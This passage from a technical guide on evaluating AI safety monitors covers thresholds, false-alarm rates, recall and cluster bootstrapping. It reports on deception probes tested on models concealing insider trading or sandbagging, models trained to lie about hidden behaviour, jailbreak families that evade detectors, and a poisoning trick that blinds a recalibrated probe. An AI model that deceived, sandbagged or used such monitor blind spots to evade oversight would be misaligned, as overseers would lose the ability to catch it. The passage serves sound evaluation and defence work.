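Converting scores to accurate probabilities does not by itself limit the FPR. *E-valuator* (2025) reports that the false-alarm rate still exceeded its target after isotonic regression, a method that adjusts scores to match observed frequencies while keeping their order. For example, if a monitor gives every case a score equal to the prevalence, its probabilities are correct on average, but every threshold flags either all cases or none.

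### Harmful cases labelled as harmless

Evaluators often treat ordinary traffic as negative because nobody has time to read it. Some of it may be harmful, and a good monitor will flag those cases. Let h be the share of hidden positives among the cases labelled negative. If the monitor scores hidden positives like any others, then

measured FPR = (1 − h) × true FPR + h × recall.

Suppose h is 0.5%, recall is 95%, and the true FPR is 0.1%. The measured FPR is then 0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 95%, or about 0.57%. Even with no false alarms, the monitor would have a measured FPR of about 0.48%. Hidden positives therefore set a minimum measured FPR, which rises with recall.

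Setting the threshold on such data does more damage. To bring the measured FPR down to 0.1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold until the monitor caught at most 20% of attacks, since 0.5% × 20% already equals the 0.1% limit.

Yao, Rava and colleagues study this problem for Neyman-Pearson thresholds in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021). In one of their examples, both classes have normal scores with means two standard deviations apart, and 15% of the cases labelled negative are really positive. The threshold with an apparent FPR of 5% has a true FPR of only 0.6%, so it stays within the limit, but its recall is 30%, compared with 64% for a threshold set on correct labels.

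They correct the threshold with an estimate of the contamination, which must be deliberately low. An estimate that was right on average failed to keep the FPR under the limit with high probability, because it was sometimes too high, and overestimating the contamination lowers the threshold too far.

For a monitor, it is usually simpler to read the cases labelled harmless that it flags. In the example with 0.5% hidden positives, 10,000 cases labelled harmless would produce about 57 alarms, of which about 47 would be real attacks. An evaluator comparing several monitors should read the cases flagged by any of them, since correcting only one monitor's alarms gives it an unfair advantage. Harmless cases mislabelled as attacks lower the measured recall. If 5% of the test cases labelled as attacks are really harmless, a perfect monitor has a measured recall of 95%.

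Some labels remain disputed even after careful reading. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to create a false belief for some purpose. A model playing a deceptive character may be following instructions. A model that contradicts an earlier statement may not be lying, because it may have taken the new prompt as true. An evaluator can count the disputed cases first as deceptive and then as not deceptive, and report the error rates from both counts.

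### When the monitored model changes

A threshold that meets its target error rates in testing can still miss them later. This is especially likely with activation probes, because every update to the monitored model can change their scores.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much a probe's error rates change when the underlying model is updated. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold for a false positive rate of 1% on 1,000 or 5,000 harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, and repeated two of these tests on a second dataset, which made 18 comparisons. Each comparison used five probes and 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.

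The FPR at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

| Update | New FPR ÷ old FPR | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat version | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat version | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
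| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat version, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher than the ratio of these two figures because it is averaged over the random splits.) In the million-request service, that would mean 151,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. In the last row, the monitor lost half of its recall, and an operator watching only the number of alarms might have mistaken the drop in alarms for an improvement.

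An operator monitoring AUROC would have missed both failures. Shire and Kim applied a published test that flags a probe as outdated if its AUROC is below 0.70 or has fallen by at least 0.05. The test raised no warning in any of the 18 comparisons.

It is less certain how common such failures are. Eight of the ten large increases came from the first nine comparisons, and the researchers hadn't chosen those updates by a rule fixed in advance. Most of those updates turned a base model into a chat model, and the probe then monitored the chat model without its chat formatting. The other nine comparisons were mostly updates between chat models with the proper formatting, and three of them had large changes. The study can't separate the effect of the formatting from that of the update, but its main result doesn't depend on doing so, since both groups include large changes in the FPR with almost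 no change in AUROC.

### When a new threshold is enough

An update can shift all the scores by a similar amount, or it can make harmful and harmless cases harder to tell apart. A new threshold corrects only the first problem. The normal model illustrates both cases for a monitor that starts with an AUROC of 0.95 and a threshold at 1% FPR.

| | AUROC | FPR at old threshold | Recall at old threshold | Recall after resetting to 1% FPR |
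|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.95 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| All scores rise by one standard deviation | 0.95 | 9% | 84% | 50% |
| Only the positives' scores fall, by 0.83 standard deviations | 0.86 | 1% | 20% | 20% |

In the second row, the positives and negatives keep their order, so a higher threshold restores both error rates. In the third row, no threshold can restore both. The FPR there hasn't changed, so an operator who checks only harmless prompts won't notice that recall has fallen from 50% to 20%.

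Most of the changes Shire and Kim observed were closer to the second row. The new mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores accounted for the change in FPR to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests, but in only 17 of the 22 tests where the FPR had changed substantially. To repair the threshold, they ran the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to give a 1% FPR, which needs no new labels. In the nine comparisons where they report the result, the average FPR returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

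Resetting the threshold didn't always restore recall. After the Mistral update in the first row of the earlier table, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update. On a second dataset, its recall fell from 71% to 63%, although AUROC dropped by only 0.004. The ranking had worsened among the highest scores, which have little effect on AUROC. An operator therefore also needs some labelled attacks to measure recall at the new threshold.

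If recall is still too low, the probe itself needs repair. Shire and Kim cite a study by Duan in which fine-tuning often reduced a probe's AUROC. Retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss, but this requires labelled examples of both classes.

The stored prompts also need to be protected from tampering and to resemble what users write. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones that had very high scores, the reset threshold caught fewer than 2% of attacks, because those ten prompts used up the whole 1% false-positive allowance. If the stored prompts are a curated set that differs from real use, resetting the threshold restores the FPR only on that set.

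## AUROC and detection rates measured on AI monitors

Several recent studies report both an AUROC and a recall at a fixed threshold for the same monitor, and the recall is often lower than the AUROC would suggest. This has three possible causes. The monitor may rank attacks poorly. It may rank them well on average but score a few percent of harmless cases even higher, so the attacks fall below any threshold strict enough to use. Or the threshold may be wrong because the calibration set was too small or too unlike later traffic.

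An evaluator can distinguish these causes with three measurements. A low AUROC on the attacks the monitor missed means poor ranking. If that AUROC is high, the evaluator measures recall at exactly the target FPR on the test data. Low recall there means that attack and benign scores overlap in the high-score tail. If that recall is acceptable but recall at the locked threshold isn't, the threshold is too high. A threshold can also be too low, in which case recall is high at first but drops when the operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms.

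### Four settings with locked thresholds

Gao evaluated monitors in four settings and fixed every threshold before the test. In Models Under Pressure, the monitor detects high-stakes user inputs. In LASR, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. In AgentDojo, it predicts whether an agent that has just read an injected instruction will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicts whether an agent using business software will fail its task. The table gives results for monitors that combine text with activations, at false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%.

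| Setting | AUROC | FPR and recall, 5% budget | FPR and recall, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20%, 58% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitor's FPR was far below the 5% limit, which probably explains many of the misses behind its 64% recall, despite an AUROC of 0.957. The calibration set had only 69 harmless cases, so the guarantee described in the previous section required a threshold that flagged none of them. For this AUROC, the normal model gives a recall of 78% at an FPR of 5% but 48% at 0.7%, so the monitor did better than its AUROC suggests. LASR also beat the normal model, which gives 57% at an FPR of 2.4%.

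More calibration data wouldn't have helped LASR much at the 5% budget. When Gao dropped the guarantee and used a looser threshold, the activation monitor's recall rose only from 72% to 75%. Most of the remaining misses occur because their scores overlap with those of high-scoring harmless requests.

Recall at a fixed budget can also rise a lot when AUROC barely changes. On Models Under Pressure, a text-only monitor had an AUROC of 0.940. Adding activations raised the AUROC by less than 0.02, but it raised recall at the 5% budget from 38% to 64%. The 95% interval for that gain was 15 to 43 points. At the 10% budget the gain was 8 points, and its interval included zero.

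On AgentDojo, a monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922 and detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% budget. That AUROC compares single attempts, while the recall counts cases made up of ten attempts each, and Gao warns against pairing the two. His main activation monitor, measured by case, had an AUROC of 0.80 and caught 2 of the 38. The low detection rate is therefore at least partly due to poor overall ranking.

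At the 10% false-alarm budget, the main activation monitor caught 20 of the 38 cases and flagged 18.7% of harmless cases. The text monitor and the combined monitor each caught 22 and flagged 20% of harmless cases. All three monitors raised about twice as many false alarms as the operator had allowed, so these recalls overstate what they could catch within the budget.

Gao also recalculated the AgentDojo results for a system that makes one attempt per case. Across ten random seeds, the text monitor's recall at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%. The number of positive cases varied by seed (the first had only 14), so this range reflects small samples as well as differences between attempts.

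ST-WebAgentBench has no recall to report because, as the previous section explained, it had too few calibration negatives to set a threshold.

These settings don't show how often monitors fail in general, because Gao didn't choose them at random. He had seen earlier results for the first two. The last two each had slightly fewer test cases than he had required in advance, and both used one layer of the same 7-billion-parameter model.

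### Thresholds set on curated prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a threshold chosen on tidy example prompts still works on what real users write. They ran four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals, plus a simple filter for improbable text, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacks were published prompts from twelve families.

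One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representations with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. The researchers set its threshold at a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real user prompts, the same threshold flagged 11.6% of harmless prompts with Llama-3, 23.6% with Llama-2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral.

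The other detectors had similar problems. On WildChat, a second set of real conversations, thresholds calibrated on Dolly gave an FPR above the 5% target in 19 of 20 detector-model combinations. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could push the FPR up to about 9%, but most of the ToxicChat results were above that. For MTK, calibrating on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave fewer false alarms, so the kind of calibration prompt mattered more than the number.

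Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using real user prompts. MTK's FPR dropped to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average recall across the twelve families fell from 97% to 57% with Llama-2 and from 93% to 74% with Llama-3. The high recall at the old thresholds had depended on false alarms that a test on curated prompts would not have revealed.

### Attack families just below the threshold

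Recall varies widely between attack families, which the average doesn't show. The table below shows MTK's results after the reset and the recall that the normal model gives for the same AUROC and FPR. The family names are the researchers' own.

| Attack family and model | AUROC | Measured recall | Recall in the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAA, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11% | 73% |
| SAA, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% | 55% |
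| Zulu, Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3% | 59% |
| AutoDAN, Mistral | 0.925 | 11% | 64% |
| AutoDAN, Llama-3 | 0.984 | 96% | 88% |

The first four rows are clear cases of overlap in the high-score tail. Scores within a family can also be tightly bunched. For SAA on Llama-2, recall rises from 11% to 100% as the FPR goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. The FPR was measured on 500 harmless prompts, so the two thresholds differ by only 11 false alarms, and a slightly different calibration sample could have made the same difference to recall. But on Llama-3, a small change in the threshold would not have prevented the miss.

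The 500 SAA prompts all share one underlying request, which could explain the bunching. To check whether the low recall came from that request, Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 attacks of the same type, each with a different request. MTK caught 11% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 2% on Vicuna, so the weakness extends to the whole type of attack.

Other detectors missed SAA because they ranked it poorly, which moving the threshold can't fix. On Llama-3, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.586 on SAA, close to chance. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09, so it usually scored these attacks below harmless prompts.

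On Llama-2, AUROC and detection rate rank the filter for improbable text and MTK in opposite orders. The filter's AUROC averaged 0.574 over the twelve families, while MTK's averaged 0.935. But at a 1% budget, the filter caught an average of 17% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%, and the filter raised fewer false alarms. The filter detects SAA perfectly but does badly on many other families, much like Monitor A in the earlier sections. At this budget, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 42% recall on any model.

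Changing the reference prompts can fix a miss but may cause others. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious references with examples resembling SAA, recall on that family rose from 0.2% to 100% with Llama-3, while average recall on the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. With Mistral, the same change lowered recall on SAA from 44% to 32% and average recall on the others from 47% to about 10%. Randomly redrawing the reference prompts moved Mistral's recall on SAA anywhere between 0% and 100%. An evaluation with a single set of references would produce only one of these values and wouldn't show how unstable it was.

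Another possible remedy is to train the monitor for the low-FPR part of the ranking. Gao tried this on LASR by optimising partial AUROC for FPRs up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who selected monitors by AUROC would therefore have rejected the monitor that did better at this budget. However, a separate version for the 5% budget reduced recall from 72% to 57%. Gao ran the 10% experiment after seeing the test results, so he treats it as exploratory, and it isn't good evidence that this kind of training works.

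The jailbreak study is limited because the attackers didn't adapt to the detectors, the models are small and fairly old, and some detectors needed changes to run on models for which they had no official version. The study computes recall over all attack prompts, including those that failed. In a manual check of 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

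### How much do easier negatives help?

Results from Apollo Research's deception probes seem to contradict these findings. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. The test scenarios included a model concealing insider trading and one deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

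The AUROCs compare deceptive responses with honest ones in the evaluation datasets, while the 1% FPR comes from chats unrelated to deception. The probe could therefore flag few ordinary chats and still flag many honest responses from a model under pressure to deceive. If scores for honest and deceptive responses were normally distributed with equal variance, a probe with an AUROC of 0.96 and a recall of 95% on the same dataset would flag 20% of that dataset's honest responses. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of them, its recall would be 56%.

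Whether the easier negatives are a flaw depends on the deployment. Suppose one harmless response in a hundred resembles the honest ones in the test scenarios, and the probe flags 20% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall FPR is then about 1.2%, so the result on ordinary chat predicts the reviewers' workload fairly well. But if the monitored agent only does tasks like those in the test scenarios, such as trading shares, the FPR is 20%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception instead of the intent to deceive, and they don't consider it good enough for a robust defence.

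The recall may also be too high because of a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026, *Did you lie?*) found the discrepancy when they repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute. After they corrected it, recall at a 1% FPR fell to 73.2%. A threshold change can lower recall without changing the probe's scores, so the error would not have been visible in its AUROC.

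They also tested detectors on 13 models they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour, after checking that the models' written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the FPR. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for. On the trained lies, the scores fell to between 0.50, which is chance, and 0.65. This drop comes from changes in both the positives and the negatives, and easier chat data can't explain it.

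Recall can be high even when the negatives are difficult. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. Their transcripts have the same structure, so the negatives match the positives about as closely as possible. A probe trained on a large collection of falsehoods separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies at an FPR of 3%, close to the 96% expected from the normal-distribution model. This result comes from one pair of specially trained models, though, and in the service with a million daily requests, a 3% FPR would mean about 30,000 false alarms a day.

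### Requests that the model would refuse anyway

Recall also depends on which harmful requests the evaluator includes. If the model would refuse a request anyway, a monitor prevents little harm by blocking it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) therefore measures recall separately on requests the model answers and requests it refuses.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each with the same intent, ranging from indirect to blunt. He sampled eight responses to each version from Gemma-4-31B-IT and counted the version as answered if at least one response complied. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The table gives the results for the indirect versions.

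| Monitor | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

The first four monitors read the text, and the other three use the model's activations. Both activation probes have a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard and catch more of the refused requests, but they catch fewer than half as many of the answered ones. Someone choosing a monitor by AUROC, or by recall on all 647 requests at looser levels, would probably prefer a probe.

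The AUROCs and overall recalls are correct, but they depend on what share of the positives the model answers. WildGuard flags 54% of the indirect requests overall, close to the 56% that the normal model predicts from its AUROC. The model complied with only 9% of the unrewritten requests. If the linear probe had the same two recalls on a benchmark with that mix, its overall recall would be 63%, three times its recall on the requests that get answers.

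Allowing more false alarms only partly closes the gap between refused and answered requests. At an FPR of 0.1%, the four text monitors catch refused requests on average 3.5 times as often as answered ones, and at 10% they still catch them 1.7 times as often. Combining monitors doesn't help much, since they tend to miss the same requests. Karne found that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. The monitors are therefore more likely to miss harmful requests that the model also fails to recognise.

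Recall on answered requests is the right measure for a monitor whose only job is to block harmful answers. It is less suitable for a monitor that also identifies users who repeatedly seek dangerous help, because refused attempts are useful evidence too. The set of answered requests also changes with every new version of the model, and a model may answer a request on the ninth attempt after refusing it eight times. An evaluator can report recall on both answered and refused requests, which requires only a few thousand extra model responses.

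Karne repeated the main comparison on a second model, Qwen3-32B. All the requests were single messages in English. Language models wrote the new versions, and human annotators checked a sample. The results for blunt wording are uncertain because the model answered only 12 of those requests.

### Alarms that come too late

A monitor that reads a response as the model writes it can stop a failure only if it raises the alarm early enough. AUROC and recall for whole responses don't depend on when the alarm comes. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, using a failure with a clear starting point, in which a model gets stuck repeating itself until it reaches the length limit.

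The dataset contained ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three models, with the first token of each loop marked. The monitors were linear probes that scored every token, with thresholds set so that 5% of healthy responses raised an alarm. The baseline raised an alarm only when a response reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, so it could never warn of a loop before the loop had used up the remaining tokens.

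| | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the length rule | 0.9990 | 0.9988 | 0.9995 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.9994 | 0.9986 | 0.9916 |
| Probe's first alarms that came before the loop | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| The same share for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Probe's median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |

The length rule and the probes also caught at least 99% of the loops, so recall at a fixed FPR doesn't separate them any better than AUROC does. Both metrics score each response as a whole, so an alarm on the last token counts as much as one before the loop begins. This differs from the jailbreak results, where the problem was with the threshold or the ranking.

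Random token scores give an AUROC of about 0.89 here. A response's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer responses have more chances of a high one. If every token gets a random score, a looping response of 4,096 tokens outscores a healthy one of n tokens with probability 4,096/(4,096 + n), which is 0.89 when n is 500. When positives are longer than negatives, an evaluator should compare a monitor's AUROC with that of random token scores instead of with 0.5.

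AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing among probes. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 probes on validation data, then compared that order with a ranking by the share of the 256 tokens before each loop that each probe flagged on test data. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.33 when they used AUROC for the validation ranking and 0.94 when they used the flagged share. But flagging more tokens doesn't necessarily mean warning earlier, because some probes flag much of the response from the start. The share of first alarms that come before the failure is easier to interpret, if the evaluator compares it with random alarms and reports recall.

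On prompts from two sources held out of training, the FPR stayed below 1%, and the probes for Llama and Mistral still caught almost every loop. But the share of first alarms that came before the loop fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

The study covers only one kind of failure, and its timings depend on where the annotators placed the start of a loop. With Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after the point where a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may have partly detected response length. Harmful actions by an agent may have a less clear starting point, and an evaluator would have to define one before measuring whether an alarm came in time.

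## Bootstrapping over question groups

The jailbreak study in the previous section used 500 prompts from the SAA attack family, all with the same underlying request. An evaluator who counted them as 500 independent tests would get a narrow confidence interval, but only for the monitor's recall on that request. The same problem arises when a test set contains paraphrases of a question, repeated samples of one model's answer, or several models' answers to the same question. The cases in such a question group share a topic, vocabulary and level of difficulty, so a monitor that misses one is more likely to miss the others.

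Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had three language models each solve 79 difficult physics questions. Eight models, including one of those three, then monitored the 237 written solutions for errors. The three solutions to each question share the same problem statement, reference answer and difficulty. Treating the solutions as independent would make the intervals too narrow, so the researchers used the 79 questions as the independent units.

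### Choosing the group

The right group depends on the population the claim is about. Anglin discusses text classifiers for data in which each person wrote several texts. If the classifier will later read texts by new people, each person's texts form a group. If it will only read texts by the people in the sample, it has to handle those people's habits of speech, and grouping by person may be unnecessary. The same reasoning applies to monitors.

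| Claim | Group |
|---|---|
| Recall on further responses to the same questions | None: resample responses within each question |
| Recall on new questions | Question, with all its paraphrases and responses |
| Recall on tasks built from new templates | Template |
| FPR on requests about new documents | Source document |
| Recall on new kinds of attack | Attack family |

Groups can be nested, as when one template produces 40 questions. The evaluator should then resample the largest unit that will be new in deployment. Resampling whole templates also accounts for similarity within each question, because every question stays with its template. Resampling individual questions would treat the 40 questions from one template as independent.

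An interval reflects only the variation that the evaluator resamples. Yeadon and colleagues chose their eight monitors deliberately and kept all eight in every resample, so their intervals describe uncertainty from the choice of questions and don't indicate how well a ninth monitor would do. If a test set contains only one attack family, no method can use it to estimate how much recall varies between families.

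### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes within a group are:

ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

For recall, the outcome is 1 if the monitor flags a positive and 0 if it does not. If ρ is 0, outcomes from the same question are no more alike than outcomes from different questions. If ρ is 1, the monitor flags either all or none of the positives from each question.

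Suppose a monitor catches 99% of the harmful responses to half of all questions and 51% of the harmful responses to the other half. Its overall recall is 75%, and ρ is about 0.3. An evaluator who draws eight questions at random has a 29% chance of getting at least six from the same half. Measured recall would then be about 87% or higher, or about 63% or lower, no matter how many responses the evaluator collected for each question.

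The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. With B cases in each group,

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

effective sample size = number of cases / design effect.

B counts only the cases the metric uses, so it is the number of positives per group for recall and the number of negatives per group for FPR.

With eight groups of 50 harmful responses and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 49, or 15.7. The effective sample size is 400/15.7, or about 25. If the measured recall is 75% and the evaluator treats all 400 responses as independent, a normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 71% to 79%. With the effective sample size, the interval is 58% to 92%.

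More responses to the same questions would barely help, because as B grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of groups divided by ρ, or 8/0.3, about 27. Spreading the same 400 responses over more questions would help much more.

| Questions | Responses per question | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 25 |
| 16 | 25 | 49 |
| 40 | 10 | 108 |
| 80 | 5 | 182 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 |

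When groups differ in size, Anglin recommends using the average size for B as a reasonable approximation. The approximation fails when one group has most of the responses. If nine questions have 10 responses each and a tenth has 310, the average is 40, which gives an effective sample size of 31 at the same ρ. Setting B to the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of responses gives 242.5 instead, and an effective sample size of about 5.

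Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced clustered standard errors to language-model evaluation. They account for correlation within groups without a separate estimate of ρ. For recall, with n positives in total, the calculation is

standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (flagged positives − recall × positives)²),

where the two counts inside the brackets are for one group and recall is the overall figure. If a monitor does unusually well on one question, all the extra catches there add up before squaring, so they count as one large deviation instead of many small ones.

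### The cluster bootstrap

Metrics such as FPR at fixed recall have no equally simple formula. The cluster bootstrap works for all of them by resampling whole groups. It reuses the monitor's existing scores, so the evaluator doesn't have to run the monitor again.

1. Label every test case with its group, and count the groups. Call this number G.
2. Draw G groups at random with replacement. Keep every case from each group drawn, and count a group's cases twice if it comes up twice.
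3. Recompute the metric on the resulting cases.
   - For the recall and FPR of a locked monitor, keep the threshold unchanged.
   - For AUROC, use every pair of a positive and a negative, including pairs from the same group.
   - For FPR at fixed recall, find the threshold again on these cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 95% percentile interval.

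Yeadon and colleagues follow this procedure with 2,000 resamples and recompute every reported statistic in each one.

Suppose the ten requests from the first section come from four questions. Question 1 produced A and B, question 2 produced C, D and E, question 3 produced F and G, and question 4 produced H, I and J. If the evaluator draws questions 1, 1, 3 and 4, the resample contains A and B twice and omits C, D and E.

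| | All ten requests | Resample |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a locked threshold of 0.65 | 75% | 67% |
| FPR at a locked threshold of 0.65 | 17% | 33% |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| FPR at 75% recall | 17% | 50% |

In the resample, the two copies of A are only two of the three positives, so reaching 75% recall requires a threshold low enough to catch G. That threshold also flags F and both copies of B.

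Four groups are far too few for a trustworthy interval, and percentile intervals can still be too narrow with 20 groups. The next section covers this problem.

### When to recompute the threshold

The last row of the table recomputes the threshold in each resample, and the first two rows don't. Whether to recompute it depends on what the metric describes. FPR at 95% recall, read from a test curve, describes the monitor's scores. A different sample of attacks would have given a different threshold, so the interval should include that variation. The recall and FPR of a locked monitor describe a system whose threshold doesn't depend on the test cases, so the evaluator should keep it fixed in every resample.

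The two intervals can differ greatly. In the normal model with an AUROC of 0.95, FPR at 95% recall is 25%. If the threshold is held fixed, 10,000 independent negatives give a 95% interval of about 24% to 26%. But choosing the threshold from 100 independent positives, as in the earlier calibration example, could by itself put the true FPR anywhere from about 15% to 35%. Reporting only the narrow interval for FPR at 95% recall therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty.

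Recomputing a locked monitor's threshold in each resample is also a mistake. The interval would then be for a monitor whose threshold is adjusted to each test set, which no operator can do.

An evaluator may also want to know how well the whole calibration procedure works, for instance before recommending it to other operators. In each repetition, the evaluator should then resample the calibration and test groups separately, set the threshold on the calibration sample, and measure the error rates on the test sample.

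### Groups with both positives and negatives

A question group can contain both classes. In the physics study, one model's solution to a question might contain an error while another's does not. The cluster bootstrap resamples these solutions together, which matters for any metric that combines the two classes, such as AUROC.

If a question's topic raises the scores of both its harmful and harmless cases, drawing that question more often raises AUROC through the positives and lowers it through the negatives, so the two effects partly cancel. Resampling positives and negatives separately removes this cancellation and makes the interval too wide.

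Obuchowski's 1997 method for clustered AUROC accounts for the same link with a formula. It computes the share of negatives that each positive outscores and the share of positives that outscore each negative. It then adds up these shares within each group and estimates the variance of AUROC from the differences between groups, including the covariance between a group's positives and negatives. The method was designed for medical data in which one patient contributes several test results. It is a useful check on a bootstrap interval for AUROC.

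In other test sets, each group contains only one class, because harmful and harmless requests come from different questions. The evaluator can resample the harmful and harmless groups separately, so every resample has the planned number of each.

### Resamples without a result

Some resamples contain no positives, which leaves recall and AUROC undefined. With eight groups, this happens in 10% of resamples if only two groups contain positives and in 34% if only one does. FPR is undefined without negatives, and precision is undefined when the monitor raises no alarms.

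Anglin excludes resamples with no positives. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) give a fuller rule in *MISLEADQA*, which averages results over six language models. They treat a rate as undefined, not as zero, when its denominator is zero. If the rate is undefined for one model, they discard the six-model average for that resample, because using only the other five would change what the average measures. They discard the resample only for the affected metric. In their study, all 10,000 resamples gave a result for both main comparisons.

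Evaluators should report how many resamples they discarded for having no positives. Discarding one in a thousand makes little difference, but if they discard one in ten, the positives come from too few groups for the interval to be very informative. Resampling groups with and without positives separately avoids resamples with no positives, but it doesn't make up for the lack of variety in the attacks.

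### Comparing two monitors

When two monitors score the same cases, the evaluator should compute the metric for each monitor on every resample and record the difference. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences form a 95% interval for the difference. If the metric requires a new threshold in each resample, the evaluator should set it separately for each monitor.

Using the same resamples for both monitors matters because hard questions tend to be hard for both. Suppose each monitor's recall has a standard error of 8.6 points, as in the example with eight questions, and the two recalls have a correlation of 0.8 across resamples. The standard error of the difference is then 5.4 points. Drawing separate resamples for each monitor would give a standard error of 12.2 points, so a real difference of 15 points would look like chance. For the same reason, two monitors can have overlapping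 intervals even when the data clearly show that one is better.

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) tested two language models as gates that could block medical AI agents from looking up patients' names, addresses and other identifying details. Of 3,832 lookups that the task required, the gate that used the agent's own model wrongly blocked 1.25%, and the gate that used a different model blocked 0.57%. A bootstrap that resampled patients, keeping all five wordings of each patient's tasks together, gave a 95% interval of 0.29 to 1.10 percentage points for the difference. Both gates received the rule used to label the lookups, so their error rates would probably be higher in a hospital.

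The same method can compare two changes in recall. Yeadon and colleagues measured how recall changed when they gave monitors the correct answer to each physics question. Average recall rose by 30 points on solutions with a wrong final answer. It fell by 8 points on 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, with an interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. The difference between the two changes was 38 points, with an interval from 26 to 51 when the researchers recomputed it in each resample. The correct answer therefore clearly helps more with the first type of error, but it is unclear whether it harms detection of the second. These comparisons include only solutions for which a monitor gave a valid verdict in every condition, so a missing verdict can't be mistaken for a change in recall.

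### Resampling within groups as well

In the hierarchical bootstrap, the evaluator draws the groups and then also draws cases with replacement from within each group, as many as the group originally had. A question with 50 responses still contributes 50, but some appear several times and others not at all.

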